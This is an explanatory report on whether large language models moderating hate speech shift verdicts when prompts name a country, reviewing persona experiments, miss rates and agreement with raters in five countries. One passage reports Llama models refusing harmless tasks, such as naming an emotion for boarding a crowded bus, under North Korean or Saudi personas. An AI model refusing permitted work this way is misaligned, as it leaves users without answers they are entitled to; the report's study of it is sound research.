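# Whether language models apply generalised Western perspectives when they moderate speech from non-Western countries

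## What would it mean for a moderation judgement to be Western?

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, restricts or removes. For years, human reviewers and simple automatic filters did most of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share because one model can apply written rules to posts in many languages. Some of their decisions change when the prompt names a country, even though the post stays the same.

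*Personalisation or Prejudice?* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2026) gives the example of a social media user who puts the chance of hating any song sung by a girl at 94%. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, whether the remark was hate speech. The model answered yes when told "You are from United States" and no when told "You are from Saudi Arabia".

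The two answers are moderation judgements, or verdicts on whether a given text is hateful, harmful or against a policy. A refusal, where a model declines to write or answer something, is a different behaviour. The added words are a country cue, which is a mention of a country added to the prompt without changing the text to be judged. Llama 3.1 may well be reproducing a low opinion of Saudi men, but at least two other explanations fit the same pair of answers, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how these models work.

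### How a language model moderates a post

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the procedure as engineers at Meta use it. The prompt joins an instruction, a policy and the content under review. From these the model estimates a probability that the content breaks the policy, and the system flags the post if

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

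where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Engineers set τ on a sample of labelled posts, lower if they mostly fear missed violations and higher if they mostly fear wrongful removals. Many models also write out their reasoning before they give a label. Liu and colleagues found that this pushes the probability towards the extremes, since the reasoning often contains the conclusion already. Their remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and combine the scores.

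The threshold matters for reading the song example. If τ is 0.5, a country cue that lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the verdict, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the verdict unchanged. We can therefore infer the direction of a shift from a flipped label, but very little about its size.

"Content" also covers more than the post. The example prompt that Liu and colleagues give has fields for the account's name, biography, follower count, recent posts and "Account stated country". So a moderation model can receive a country in ordinary use, without a researcher adding it.

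Older systems use dedicated classifiers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) describes how these are usually built: policy staff write guidelines, annotators label posts by those guidelines, and the classifier is trained to match the labels. A general model skips the labelling and takes the policy as text in its prompt. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, the developer supplies a written policy and the model returns a label with its reasons, as *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) explains.

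In a dedicated classifier, a national slant would most likely come from the annotators and their guidelines. In a general model, it could come from pre-training, when the model learned to predict large amounts of text, or from post-training, when its developer tuned it with examples and ratings. Few written policies settle whether a quip about girls' singing amounts to an attack on women, so the model has to draw on something beyond the policy. Neumann and Turk argue that a policy in the prompt can never govern a model's behaviour completely. Palla and colleagues warn that changing a policy's paragraphs to bullet points can change a model's output, and that there is no large labelled dataset between the policy and the output to average out such effects.

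In practice the two designs overlap. Liu and colleagues train general models further on expert labels, and report that a few hundred examples often work as well as tens of thousands did under the earlier training method. Policy makers at the company label the first few hundred themselves. This is efficient, but it lets a small group's reading of the rules influence many decisions. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European civil society group ECNL, objects to this concentration of influence, writing that companies outsource the labelling to poorly paid workers around the world while culturally homogeneous groups, such as those in Silicon Valley, write the guidelines. If Wisniak is right, a Western standard can be in place before any prompt names a country.

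### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

These questions matter in practice because platforms no longer rely mainly on people for moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and would rely less on outside contractors. The company says the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online (its earlier coverage was about 80 languages) and can adapt to "cultural nuance", regional code words and slang. People will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

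By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which summarises the original Financial Times report, gives the 90% as a share of the review workload, to be reached by the end of the year and only for specific content formats. Meta first used Google's Gemini for the job, then switched to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Such a model can inherit whatever slant those moderators and their guidelines had.

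Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the new systems cope with local speech. In November, employees told the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it should leave up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company's reply that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, because an average over all users can improve while results for speakers of Pashto or Sinhala get worse. Meta's statement gives no breakdown by country or language.

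Human moderation has also had serious gaps. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from the civil society network APC, describes how inflammatory posts spread unchecked on Facebook before the anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018. A consultancy that Meta hired later found that the company had "only two resource persons" to review content in Sinhala. A model with a mild national slant might still be an improvement on that. Models can do harm both by clearing hateful posts too easily, which fails the people those posts target, and by flagging too much, which silences ordinary speakers.

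### Four places where a country can enter

Experiments on "country bias" often test quite different things. The country may be that of the speaker, the persona given to the model, the group under discussion, or the person using the system.

A speaker cue indicates where the text was written, for example "The following statement was made in Singapore". The account-country slot in Meta's example prompt also provides this information. Some change in the verdict can be appropriate when the cue is added, because a word that is a slur in one country may be harmless in another.

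A persona prompt tells the model who it is, as in the song example. The actual experiments used stronger wording than that illustration. They told the model to "adopt the identity" of someone from the country and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which invites it to play a role. If the model clears the post, the label alone doesn't show whether it was playing a bigot well or assuming that all Saudis are bigots.

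The country or community can also be what the text is about, in which case the text itself changes from one test to the next. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) used template sentences in which only the name of the target group varies. All the models scored the sentences as more hateful when they mentioned Muslims, Black people or gay people, and as less hateful when they mentioned women or disabled people. The gap reached 33.9% for Black people, in a classifier trained specifically to reduce bias. If Llama 3.1 shares this pattern, its initial score for a jibe about girls may be close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to reverse the judgement.

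Finally, there is the user's own location or language. Commercial assistants often receive the user's country in a hidden profile. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models such profiles for 193 countries and then made requests that had nothing to do with geography. When asked for a metaphor about time with the location set to Kiribati, one model wrote about the tides there. These tests show that models pick up the location, but they concern writing, so they don't show how location affects a moderation judgement. Language is also a poor stand-in for country. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues point out in *From Languages to Geographies* that researchers have traditionally built hate speech datasets by language, which hides the differences between countries that share one.

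Findings about one of these entry points do not carry over to the others. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested geographic cues and persona cues separately on two models of that period. The geographic cues brought the models closer to regional opinion, whereas the personas mainly made the labels more variable. Piot and colleagues found a similar difference between language and persona. Translating the posts barely changed how much hate speech Llama 3.1 missed, while the country personas more than doubled the amount missed.

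Their own study has a gap of this kind. The memory feature of commercial chatbots, which may store the fact that a user lives in Saudi Arabia, prompted the study, but they tested the effect of telling a model to become a Saudi. A stored fact about the user contains no such instruction, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of memory.

### What "Western" covers

Most of this research uses "Western" to mean something like the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Psychologists use a related label, WEIRD, for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that they have studied most. The societies these labels cover do not share a single view of hateful speech. American constitutional law protects much expression that German law punishes, so there is no single Western verdict for a model to copy on many borderline posts. Models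 also do not treat the West as one place. *Never tell an AI you're from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) looked for geographic prejudice in four open-weight models and advised readers to emphasise any link to Stockholm or Amsterdam on a résumé.

"Non-Western" is an even looser term. Piot and colleagues describe their original data as lacking "Non-Western countries", although posts from India are among the most numerous in it. To fill the gap, they drew twelve countries at random from the bottom of international rankings of human rights, LGBTQ+ equality and women's rights. The twelve included Afghanistan, China and Saudi Arabia, but also Belarus, Cuba and Nicaragua. "Non-Western" in their results therefore means something close to "poorly rated on rights", and results for Japan, Chile or Botswana might be quite different.

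Calling a judgement Western is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that the model applies a Western standard to every post, wherever the post comes from, or that it adjusts its verdicts to fit a Western picture of other countries. A model that applied American norms to everyone would have flagged the song remark both times, but Llama 3.1 let it pass for Saudi Arabia. If anything about that answer is Western, it is the picture of Saudi Arabia and not the standard.

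### Three explanations for a changed verdict

Piot and colleagues asked whether models reflect "generalised Western perspectives and mainstream narratives" about certain nations. On this *narrative* explanation, the model has learned from its training text that Saudi men look down on women, so it plays a Saudi who sees nothing wrong with the song remark. It should then also clear the remark when it plays an Afghan or a Qatari, since much the same story is told about all three countries. The Saudi persona should become stricter when the post insults Islam instead. And Saudis who label the song remark themselves should often call it hateful where the model did not.

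According to the *context* explanation, the model knows facts about a country, such as its laws, conflicts, group relations and slang, that change what a text means or may cause there. If the model uses these facts, its verdicts should follow those of in-country raters (people from the country who label the same texts), whether that makes it harsher or more lenient. For example, where the authorities keep women from performing in public, a sneer at girls who sing could sound like support for the ban, so local knowledge would make the model harsher. Verdicts should also differ between neighbouring countries with different laws, but they should hardly change from country to country for posts with no local meaning.

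The third possibility is that the extra words disturb the model and the country hardly matters. This *artefact* explanation predicts that the verdict on the song remark will also change for Norway, for an invented country or for a blank field, and that it may change back when someone rephrases the instruction. Col and Chan have the most direct evidence that such effects exist. Llama 3.1 mentioned places in 0.04% of its answers when the prompt had no profile. With a profile that gave the location as "Unknown", the rate was up to 2.86%, and with a real country it reached 31.72%. Adding the profile without a country thus multiplied the rate by about 72, and naming a country multiplied it by a further 11. Some of the first increase came from copying, since the models took "Unknown" for a place and wrote of "the kingdom of Unknown". Still, anyone who had compared only the first and last figures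 would have attributed the whole change to geography. Piot and colleagues' results hint at the same effect, since Llama 3.1 missed more hate speech even when prompted as an American than when given no country.

The explanations can all be partly true, as the two multipliers suggest. An artefact is the easiest to isolate, because a researcher can swap in a neutral or fictional country. Narrative and context are much harder to separate, and the choice of countries in *Personalisation or Prejudice?* makes it harder still. One of the rankings behind that choice singles out countries whose laws require a married woman to obey her husband. In such a country the Western cliché matches the law, so a model that is lenient on a sexist post could be following either. Labels from Saudis or Afghans for the same posts could help separate the two, but Piot and colleagues did not set out to compare the models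 with the countries' actual social and political conditions.

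## What happens when a model is told that it is from Afghanistan, China or Saudi Arabia?

Llama 3.1 misses much more hate speech when it is told that it is from one of these countries. In the experiment behind the song example, Piot and colleagues found that it failed to flag 32% of hateful posts with no persona, 67% with an Afghan persona, 64% with a Chinese one and 78% with a Saudi one. But it also missed about 60% with an American persona, and two of the other four models became stricter about hateful posts.

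### How the experiment worked

The posts came from MetaHate, a collection of more than 1.2 million labelled English posts that the same researchers had assembled from 36 earlier datasets. Only 24,132 of these posts recorded the author's country, and many of those came from the United States, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. The researchers used 4,826 of them for the test and kept the rest to try retraining the models. A model told that it was from Saudi Arabia or Afghanistan was therefore mostly judging English posts by people from other countries.

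The team tested five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral's Nemo, Google's Gemma 3, a small DeepSeek reasoning model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. They avoided commercial models because a company may place its own filter between the model and the user, and outsiders can't tell which one produced an answer. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025 and were run in compressed form, so the results come from small models of an older generation.

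Piot and colleagues first told the model to adopt an Afghan identity, then gave it the task "Determine whether a social media message is hateful or not" and required an answer of True or False. They included no definition of hate speech and no platform policy, so the model could use whatever standard it associated with the identity. The persona wording is one of three templates from earlier research. They did not try the other two, one of which opens with "You are" followed by the persona.

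Each model judged every post once without a persona and once for each of twelve countries. The researchers then repeated this with the posts translated into each country's official language, for a total of 125,476 answers per model. They set the models to always give their most probable answer, so random variation between runs can explain very little of the results below.

Their main measure of change is the false negative rate, or miss rate:

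miss rate = hateful posts the model cleared ÷ all hateful posts it judged

"Hateful" here means that the original dataset labelled the post that way.

### Three models became more lenient and two became harsher

| Model | No persona | Country persona | Translated post | Persona and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.4% | 71.4% | 32.2% | 71.2% |
| Nemo | 17.0% | 30.7% | 17.5% | 26.6% |
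| Gemma 3 | 54.1% | 75.1% | 56.3% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek | 42.4% | 31.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 8.4% |

*Miss rates in the experiment by Piot and colleagues, with the twelve countries pooled.*

Translation alone changed no model's miss rate by much more than two percentage points, but it made four of the five models less accurate overall. When the researchers combined translation with a persona, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek each produced more than 7,000 unusable answers. The researchers discarded these, so the last column covers only the remaining answers.

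The persona had a much bigger effect. It made DeepSeek label more posts as hateful and Llama 3.1 label fewer. DeepSeek missed fewer hateful posts with a persona, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 59%, which is only possible if it flagged far more harmless posts. The published scores imply that the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 12% to over 40%. For Llama 3.1, they imply a fall from about 16% to about 9%.

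This doesn't fit well with the narrative explanation, which would lead us to expect leniency. Llama 3.1 fits that explanation, but the DeepSeek model doesn't, even though it is a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained further. Someone could reply that the DeepSeek model was imitating a government censor, which is another Western cliché about the same countries. But if leniency and harshness both count as evidence of stereotyping, we can't use the miss rates to test for it.

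### Afghanistan and China are in the lower half of the list

Llama 3.1 reacted most strongly, so Piot and colleagues broke its results down by country. They give the number of misses and the miss rate for each persona. Dividing the number of misses by the miss rate gives the number of hateful posts on which each rate is based.

| Persona | Miss rate | Hateful posts behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
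| North Korea | 91.7% | 564 |
| Cuba | 79.8% | 1,117 |
| Russia | 78.9% | 1,214 |
| Brunei | 78.6% | 1,228 |
| Saudi Arabia | 77.5% | 1,090 |
| Nicaragua | 76.5% | 1,224 |
| Qatar | 72.5% | 1,238 |
| Belarus | 70.2% | 1,169 |
| Australia | 69.6% | 112 |
| Afghanistan | 66.7% | 1,287 |
| China | 64.3% | 1,267 |
| Nigeria | 62.1% | 1,316 |
| Uganda | 62.0% | 1,314 |
| United States | 59.8% | 927 |
| United Kingdom | 54.0% | 50 |
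| None | 32.4% | 1,316 |

*Llama 3.1, English posts. The last column is calculated from the figures of Piot and colleagues.*

Llama 3.1 became more lenient when told that it was from Afghanistan, China or Saudi Arabia, but only Saudi Arabia had one of the larger effects. Afghanistan and China ranked ninth and tenth of the twelve countries. The order does not look much like how Westerners might rank these countries by prejudice. If the model were drawing on stereotypes about misogyny or homophobia, we would expect Afghanistan and Uganda near the top and Cuba and Nicaragua lower down, but the reverse happened.

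Piot and colleagues write that the British and American miss rates were "around 80% of the baseline", which would mean that the model did better with those personas than with none, but their figures show otherwise. They presumably meant about 80% *above* the baseline, which is close to the American result.

The counts also imply that the American, British and Australian personas judged only posts by authors from those countries, while the other twelve judged the full set. The British rate is therefore based on only fifty posts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%. The researchers also do not report how Llama 3.1 handled those fifty posts without a persona.

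Even with that caution, the American row is the most informative in the table. The miss rate rose by 27 points, from 32% to 60%, when the prompt named the United States, and by 32 points when it named China. If the American posts were about as hard as the rest, most of the increase seen with China would have appeared whichever country the prompt named.

The country still made some difference. When Llama 3.1 judged the same posts under the same wording, it missed 62% as a Nigerian and 79% as a Bruneian, a gap that a pure artefact wouldn't produce.

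Nemo's result seems closer to a pure artefact. Piot and colleagues write that the target countries did not have higher miss rates in this model, although the pooled rate nearly doubled. Both can be true if the rate rose by a similar amount for every country. Australia was the exception, at 47%.

### The answers that dropped out

North Korea's 92% is based on only 564 hateful posts, whereas the same model gave usable answers on 1,316 with no persona. This is probably because Piot and colleagues removed invalid replies, such as "I cannot perform this action", before they calculated the rates. If so, Llama 3.1 gave no usable verdict on 57% of the hateful posts with the North Korean persona. The next largest drops in the number of posts are for Saudi Arabia (17%), Cuba (15%) and Belarus (11%). The drop is 4% for China, 2% for Afghanistan and almost zero for Nigeria and Uganda.

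The missing posts could change the ranking. The Saudi miss rate would be 64%, slightly below the Afghan one, if Llama 3.1 had flagged all of them, and 81% if it had cleared them all. North Korea's rate could be anywhere from 39% to 96%, so it may not belong at the top of the list.

When a moderation model refuses to judge a post, the platform still has to keep the post up, take it down or send it to a person, so it can't leave refusals out of its statistics. In the Saudi and North Korean rows, moderation judgements change and refusals rise, but the published miss rates show only the change in judgements.

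### Which kinds of hate were affected?

We can't tell from this experiment. The song remark is sexist, but Piot and colleagues did not report separate results for sexist, racist, religious and homophobic posts. This is a serious gap because the narrative explanation predicts opposite shifts for insults to women and insults to Islam, and an overall miss rate averages the two.

The researchers give no full breakdown, but they read 100 posts that the models missed after retraining. In 14% of these, the hate was implicit, without swear words, and most of those posts were about women. One said that women skaters can't make a fall look graceful the way men can. Another 7% used rhetorical questions, comparisons or sarcasm.

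The largest group, at 74%, consisted of posts whose original labels the researchers doubted. Their example is "I hate racist people very much", which the dataset labels as hate speech. A model that correctly clears this post is counted as having missed hate speech.

Bad labels alone can't explain the rise from 32% to 67%, since the labels were the same with and without the Afghan persona, but they may affect what the rise means. Posts with doubtful labels are likely to be borderline for the model too, so a small shift in either direction would change how it classifies many of them at once. It would help to know how many of the extra misses were slurs and threats, and how many were posts like "I hate racist people". The sample can't show this because it came from models that had already been retrained.

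### The researchers' explanation

Piot and colleagues describe the changed verdicts as geographic bias. They offer a specific mechanism for only one country, Australia, which is Western. Llama 3.1 and Nemo both missed a lot of hate speech when told they were from Australia. The researchers suggest that the models have learned that Australians are prejudiced against refugees and immigrants, and so overlook hate against those groups. They cite a 2005 study of Australian attitudes to refugees.

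This is a reasonable guess, but they could have checked it by reading the hateful Australian posts and counting how many were about refugees. There were only about 112, few enough to read in an afternoon. A simpler possibility is that two models did badly with the Australian persona because it judged only posts by Australians, and those posts are hard. The miss rate for the same posts without a persona would show which explanation was right.

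A more basic problem with the explanation in terms of Western narratives is that the experiment used persona prompts and gave no cues about who wrote the posts. The model had to say how a Saudi would respond to a post, most likely one by an American or an Indian. A model with a crude view of Saudis might show it only when asked to play one, and still moderate posts by actual Saudis well. It might also play a Saudi without showing that view but moderate Saudi posts badly.

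Piot and colleagues nearly concede this in the paper's 2025 preprint. They write that their goal is "not to use LLMs as hate speech detectors" but to study how the models behave in conversation. They also warn that the retraining they propose may make models less sensitive to context-dependent signals.

The experiment also lacks two comparisons. One is a persona with no nationality, such as "someone" or "a person from a small town", which would show how much of the change comes from role-play itself. The other is a persona from a non-Western country with a good record on rights. If Llama 3.1 had also missed 70% of hateful posts when given a Japanese persona, a stereotype about illiberal countries would be an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that the verdicts depend heavily on the persona, but it gives little reason to prefer the researchers' explanation of why.

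### National personas outside moderation

A study of emotions gives better evidence of stereotyping. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told four models to take on 110 nationalities, using the three persona templates from which Piot and colleagues took theirs. They asked the models which emotion they would feel in 7,665 everyday situations, such as after a fight with their parents. The models tended to assign shame to people from the Asia-Pacific region and fear and joy to Africans.

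The researchers also asked for reasons. One situation was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. When told it was Chinese, Llama 3.2 chose shame, and its reason cited "the Confucian values of familial unity and cooperation". When told it was Indian, it chose frustration, and its reason was that heated discussions are common in India because of family expectations. When told it was American, it chose anxiety because the argument might harm the relationship, and didn't mention national culture.

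This looks much like a generalised Western perspective, since the model treats the American as an individual and the others as examples of their national cultures. But the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its answer, and the question was about feelings, not hate speech. Still, it shows that one sentence naming a country is enough to make a small Llama model write textbook descriptions of national character. Piot and colleagues allowed only True or False answers, so nobody can check whether the same thing happened with hate speech.

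Kamruzzaman and colleagues also counted refusals. Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini almost never refused. Llama 3.2 refused 27% of prompts when told it was North Korean, 15% when told it was Saudi, and a little over 9% when told it was Iraqi or Afghan. China was not among the ten countries with the most refusals. When told it was North Korean, Llama 3.2 sometimes declined to name an emotion for getting into a crowded bus, or for a father's return home after a long illness.

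The researchers suspect that overcautious safety training is the cause, and the bus example supports this because it is harmless. Their count is inexact because the phrases they searched for include the bare words "sorry" and "don't", which could appear in a genuine answer. This is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between North Korea and Germany.

North Korea and Saudi Arabia also produce the most unusable answers in the hate speech experiment, which used a different Llama model and a different task. The results for Afghanistan are less consistent, at 9% here and about 2% there. Llama models of that period seem to have learned to treat certain country names as a warning sign. It is less clear whether this pattern is "Western", because the top ten also includes Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Switzerland and Germany, and no familiar Western narrative groups Switzerland with Somalia.

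### A location without a role

A commercial assistant is more likely to receive a user's location than an instruction to role-play as an Afghan. Col and Chan's study is closer to the first case, since its prompts gave a country without asking for role-play. They either put the country in a profile block before the request or told the model in its system instructions that it was helping a user there. The study counted place names in answers to requests unrelated to geography.

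All five models responded to the location, including some from 2025 and later, but the strength of the response depended on where the country appeared in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country in 16% of answers when it was in the profile block, and in under 4% when it was in the system instructions. GPT-5-nano showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Since the country was the same in both cases, testing only one placement can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's sensitivity.

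When the researchers averaged over the placements, every model made unprompted references to the user's own country most often for users in Oceania, and least or second least often for users in Asia. The narrative explanation would not suggest this pattern either. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with the rate. But Col and Chan counted only explicit place names, so they would have missed a model that became more tolerant of sexism for a user in Riyadh without naming a place.

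More recent models still treat countries unequally in a task closer to judgement. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models descriptions of possible war crimes and similar violations, then swapped the aggressor and the victim while keeping the facts the same. Another model scored each pair of answers for unequal treatment on a scale from 0 to 15. Every model was less even-handed with pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, such as China and the United States, than with fictional or uncontested pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

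Abboud and colleagues included the kind of control that the hate speech experiment lacks. They reworded only the opening sentence and kept the countries the same, and the answers still differed substantially. Swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points, so both the wording and the country affected these models' answers. However, the answers were legal analyses of countries' actions rather than judgements about people's posts.

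### Personas with no country in them

Political personas are another way to check whether nationality is needed at all. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. They had each model answer a political questionnaire as each person, and picked the 400 personas with the most extreme results. The models then judged 10,000 posts as those people.

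Giving the models a persona barely changed their accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% accurate on average with one, though one small model that judged images did get clearly worse. But the same Llama model flagged 31.5% of posts when given personas on the authoritarian right and 36.7% when given personas on the libertarian left.

Accuracy can stay level through such a shift because one kind of error replaces another. The left-libertarian personas caught 84% of the hateful posts, compared with 74% for the right-authoritarian ones, but they also flagged more harmless posts, so accuracy barely changed. An engineer who watched only the accuracy figure would have missed the change in whose posts were removed.

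The direction of the shift also depended on the target. Civelli and colleagues gave the models 688 hateful posts about political groups. With the larger Llama model, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged more attacks on their own side than the opposing personas did. Left-wing personas flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals, compared with 51% for right-wing personas. For attacks on conservatives, the figures were 54% and 62%. The 8-billion-parameter version was stricter with left-wing personas, whoever the target was. The country experiment needed a similar breakdown by target.

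Other personas have similar effects. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) used personality types from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. "Thinking" personas made four open models more confident that a post was hateful, but among the human participants, "Feeling" types labelled more posts as hateful. A persona can therefore shift verdicts systematically without matching how the real group judges posts, which is a good reason not to treat the Saudi result as information about Saudis.

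Role-play alone probably does not explain all of the missed hate speech. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 appears in both the country and the political experiments, and it missed 71% of hateful posts with country personas but between 28% and 31% with extreme political ones. The comparison is rough because the posts and prompts differed, but adopting a persona evidently does not always make this model miss so much hate speech. Something about the nationalities, or about the order to stay "in strict accordance" with them, had a larger effect.

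Later models may react less to personas. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested three models on 500 posts, using personas that varied in age, gender, race, religion, education, loneliness or politics. They measured agreement between personas on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, agreement was above 0.8 in every category. Mistral Medium was similar except on politics, where agreement fell to 0.57. These two models mostly gave the same labels whatever the persona's religion, including Islam. Qwen3's agreement was 0.66 or lower in every category.

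All three models also overestimated how hateful the posts were, with and without a persona, whereas Llama 3.1 had erred towards leniency once it was given a country. Yang and colleagues did not test nationalities, but their results suggest that a current model told that it is from Saudi Arabia might change its verdicts less than Llama 3.1 did, and that its mistakes might be flagging acceptable posts rather than missing hateful ones.

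A persona prompt can change moderation judgements even when it doesn't name a country, and for Llama 3.1 the choice of country made a further difference. It is still unclear why a particular country has the effect it does. Researchers could answer part of this question by rerunning the experiment with a persona of no nationality, using the same posts for every country and counting refusals. The rest depends on what people in Kabul, Shanghai or Riyadh would say about the posts, which none of these experiments measured.

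## Do models agree with people in the countries concerned?

Models agree with local people on most test posts, at least in the few countries where researchers have compared their judgements. Among older models, GPT-4 agreed noticeably more often with Americans than with Singaporeans. Naming the country in the prompt helped one model but made no difference to GPT-4. None of these studies has a separate panel of raters from Afghanistan, China or Saudi Arabia, so they can't establish what Llama 3.1's persona results mean.

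We need in-country raters to judge whether a model was right to change its verdict with the persona. Llama 3.1 called the remark about girls' singing hateful when given an American persona and acceptable when given a Saudi one. That change was a mistake if most Saudis who read the remark would call it hateful, but if most would let it pass, the model described local opinion correctly, however unpleasant that opinion may be. Piot and colleagues' labels can't settle this because they were the same for every persona.

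Whether a model agrees with local people can also depend on what the raters are asked. Researchers can ask them for their own view of a post or ask them to apply a platform's written rules. A Nigerian who finds a tweet vile might still conclude that Twitter's policy allows it, so a model could match local people on one question and not the other.

### How far people in five countries disagree

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people for their own views on the 1,580 English posts in their dataset, CREHate. They took 980 posts from an earlier, mostly North American collection and gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, with 150 each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. Local people supplied the search words for these 600, such as insulting names for groups in their country.

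The team then recruited 1,061 raters in those four countries and the United States. All were nationals who lived in their country and had spent most of their lives there. After reading the United Nations definition, five raters from each country labelled each post as hate or non-hate, and the majority choice became that country's label.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8%, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

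Much of the disagreement in these figures has little to do with nationality. Lee and colleagues also drew two random groups of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post, ignoring their countries, and compared the two majority verdicts. These random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, while the average pair of countries disagreed on 21%. Nationality therefore adds about two percentage points on average, although it adds about seven for Singapore and South Africa. Those seven points may not be purely cultural, because the team recruited Singaporeans and South Africans through different crowdsourcing companies.

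Two of the researchers read 400 of the posts on which the countries disagreed and noted the likely reason. Sarcasm was the most common, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. Missing background knowledge was less common. This fits poorly with a simple version of the context explanation, in which countries disagree because their people know different facts.

Local knowledge clearly mattered for some posts. Australian raters called a post with a slur for Aboriginal people hateful, while Americans and Singaporeans did not, presumably because many of them didn't know the word. Another post, from Singapore, complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Australian and British raters judged it hateful, but Singaporeans did not.

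A model that flagged the Malay post would be wrong by the Singaporean label. But that label is a vote of five people in a country with several large ethnic groups, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that those groups may see such posts differently. If none of the five was Malay, the label is weak evidence of how Malays in Singapore would take the post. In-country raters can reflect the views of a country's majority but not those of the group a post attacks.

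### GPT-4 agreed most with Americans

Lee and colleagues tested five models, all since replaced by newer ones, on these posts. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy, meaning the share of posts on which a model gave the same verdict as a country's raters. The researchers first asked GPT-4 about each post without naming a country, then asked whether the post was hateful "in" a particular country.

| Raters' country | No country in the prompt | Raters' own country in the prompt |
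|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.64% | 80.26% |
| United Kingdom | 79.66% | 79.66% |
| South Africa | 78.03% | 77.44% |
| Australia | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| Singapore | 74.65% | 73.27% |

*GPT-4's agreement with each country's labels, from Lee and colleagues.*

Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4 was six points closer to American raters than to Singaporean ones. Singaporean raters also agreed less with one another, which would lower any model's score. But the gap was larger on posts where all five raters from a country agreed. GPT-4 matched 95% of the unanimous American labels and 87% of the unanimous Singaporean ones.

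The human results put the six points in context. South African raters matched Singapore's labels on 74.0% of posts, and the published statistics imply that British raters matched them on about 77%. GPT-4 matched them on 74.65%, so it agreed with Singaporean opinion about as often as an ordinary panel of foreigners would have.

Failure to understand Singaporean English is an unlikely cause. The gap between American and Singaporean labels was 6.8 points on the older, mostly American posts and 4.7 points on the newly collected posts, a quarter of which came from Singapore. If slang were the problem, the gap should have been wider on the new posts. The result suggests that GPT-4 and Singaporeans had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

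This result suggests that GPT-4 applied something close to an American standard to every post, which is one of the two meanings of "Western" set out at the start. The prompt named no country, so we can't tell from the result whether the model also had a Western picture of Singapore. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether GPT-4 was too strict or too lenient by Singaporean standards.

The other models tested on the same posts do not all show this pattern. Lee and colleagues describe both GPT models as more accurate on the labels of the "core Anglosphere" (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States), but GPT-3.5 matched Singaporeans on 71.9% of posts and Americans on 70.6%. FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google, matched each country's labels on roughly 67% to 69% of posts. OPT, an older model, matched Americans more often than Singaporeans, on 69.3% of posts compared with 64.1%.

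### Naming the country did not help GPT-4

As the table shows, a country cue never increased GPT-4's agreement with that country's raters. It slightly reduced agreement for Singapore, where there was most room to improve.

Adding a country cue changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's verdicts, or somewhat more than a hundred posts. Because there are only two labels, each change either corrected a wrong verdict or made a correct one wrong. Accuracy on Singapore's labels fell by 1.4 points, so about 60% of the changes must have made a correct verdict wrong.

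Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in Britain lowered its agreement with Singaporeans by 1.1 points. Asking about South Africa lowered it by 1.7 points, and asking about Singapore lowered it by an amount in between. Since every country name had much the same effect, the drop looks like an artefact of the added words. If GPT-4 had used real knowledge of Singapore, its agreement with Singaporeans should have risen when the prompt named Singapore and stayed the same when it named another country.

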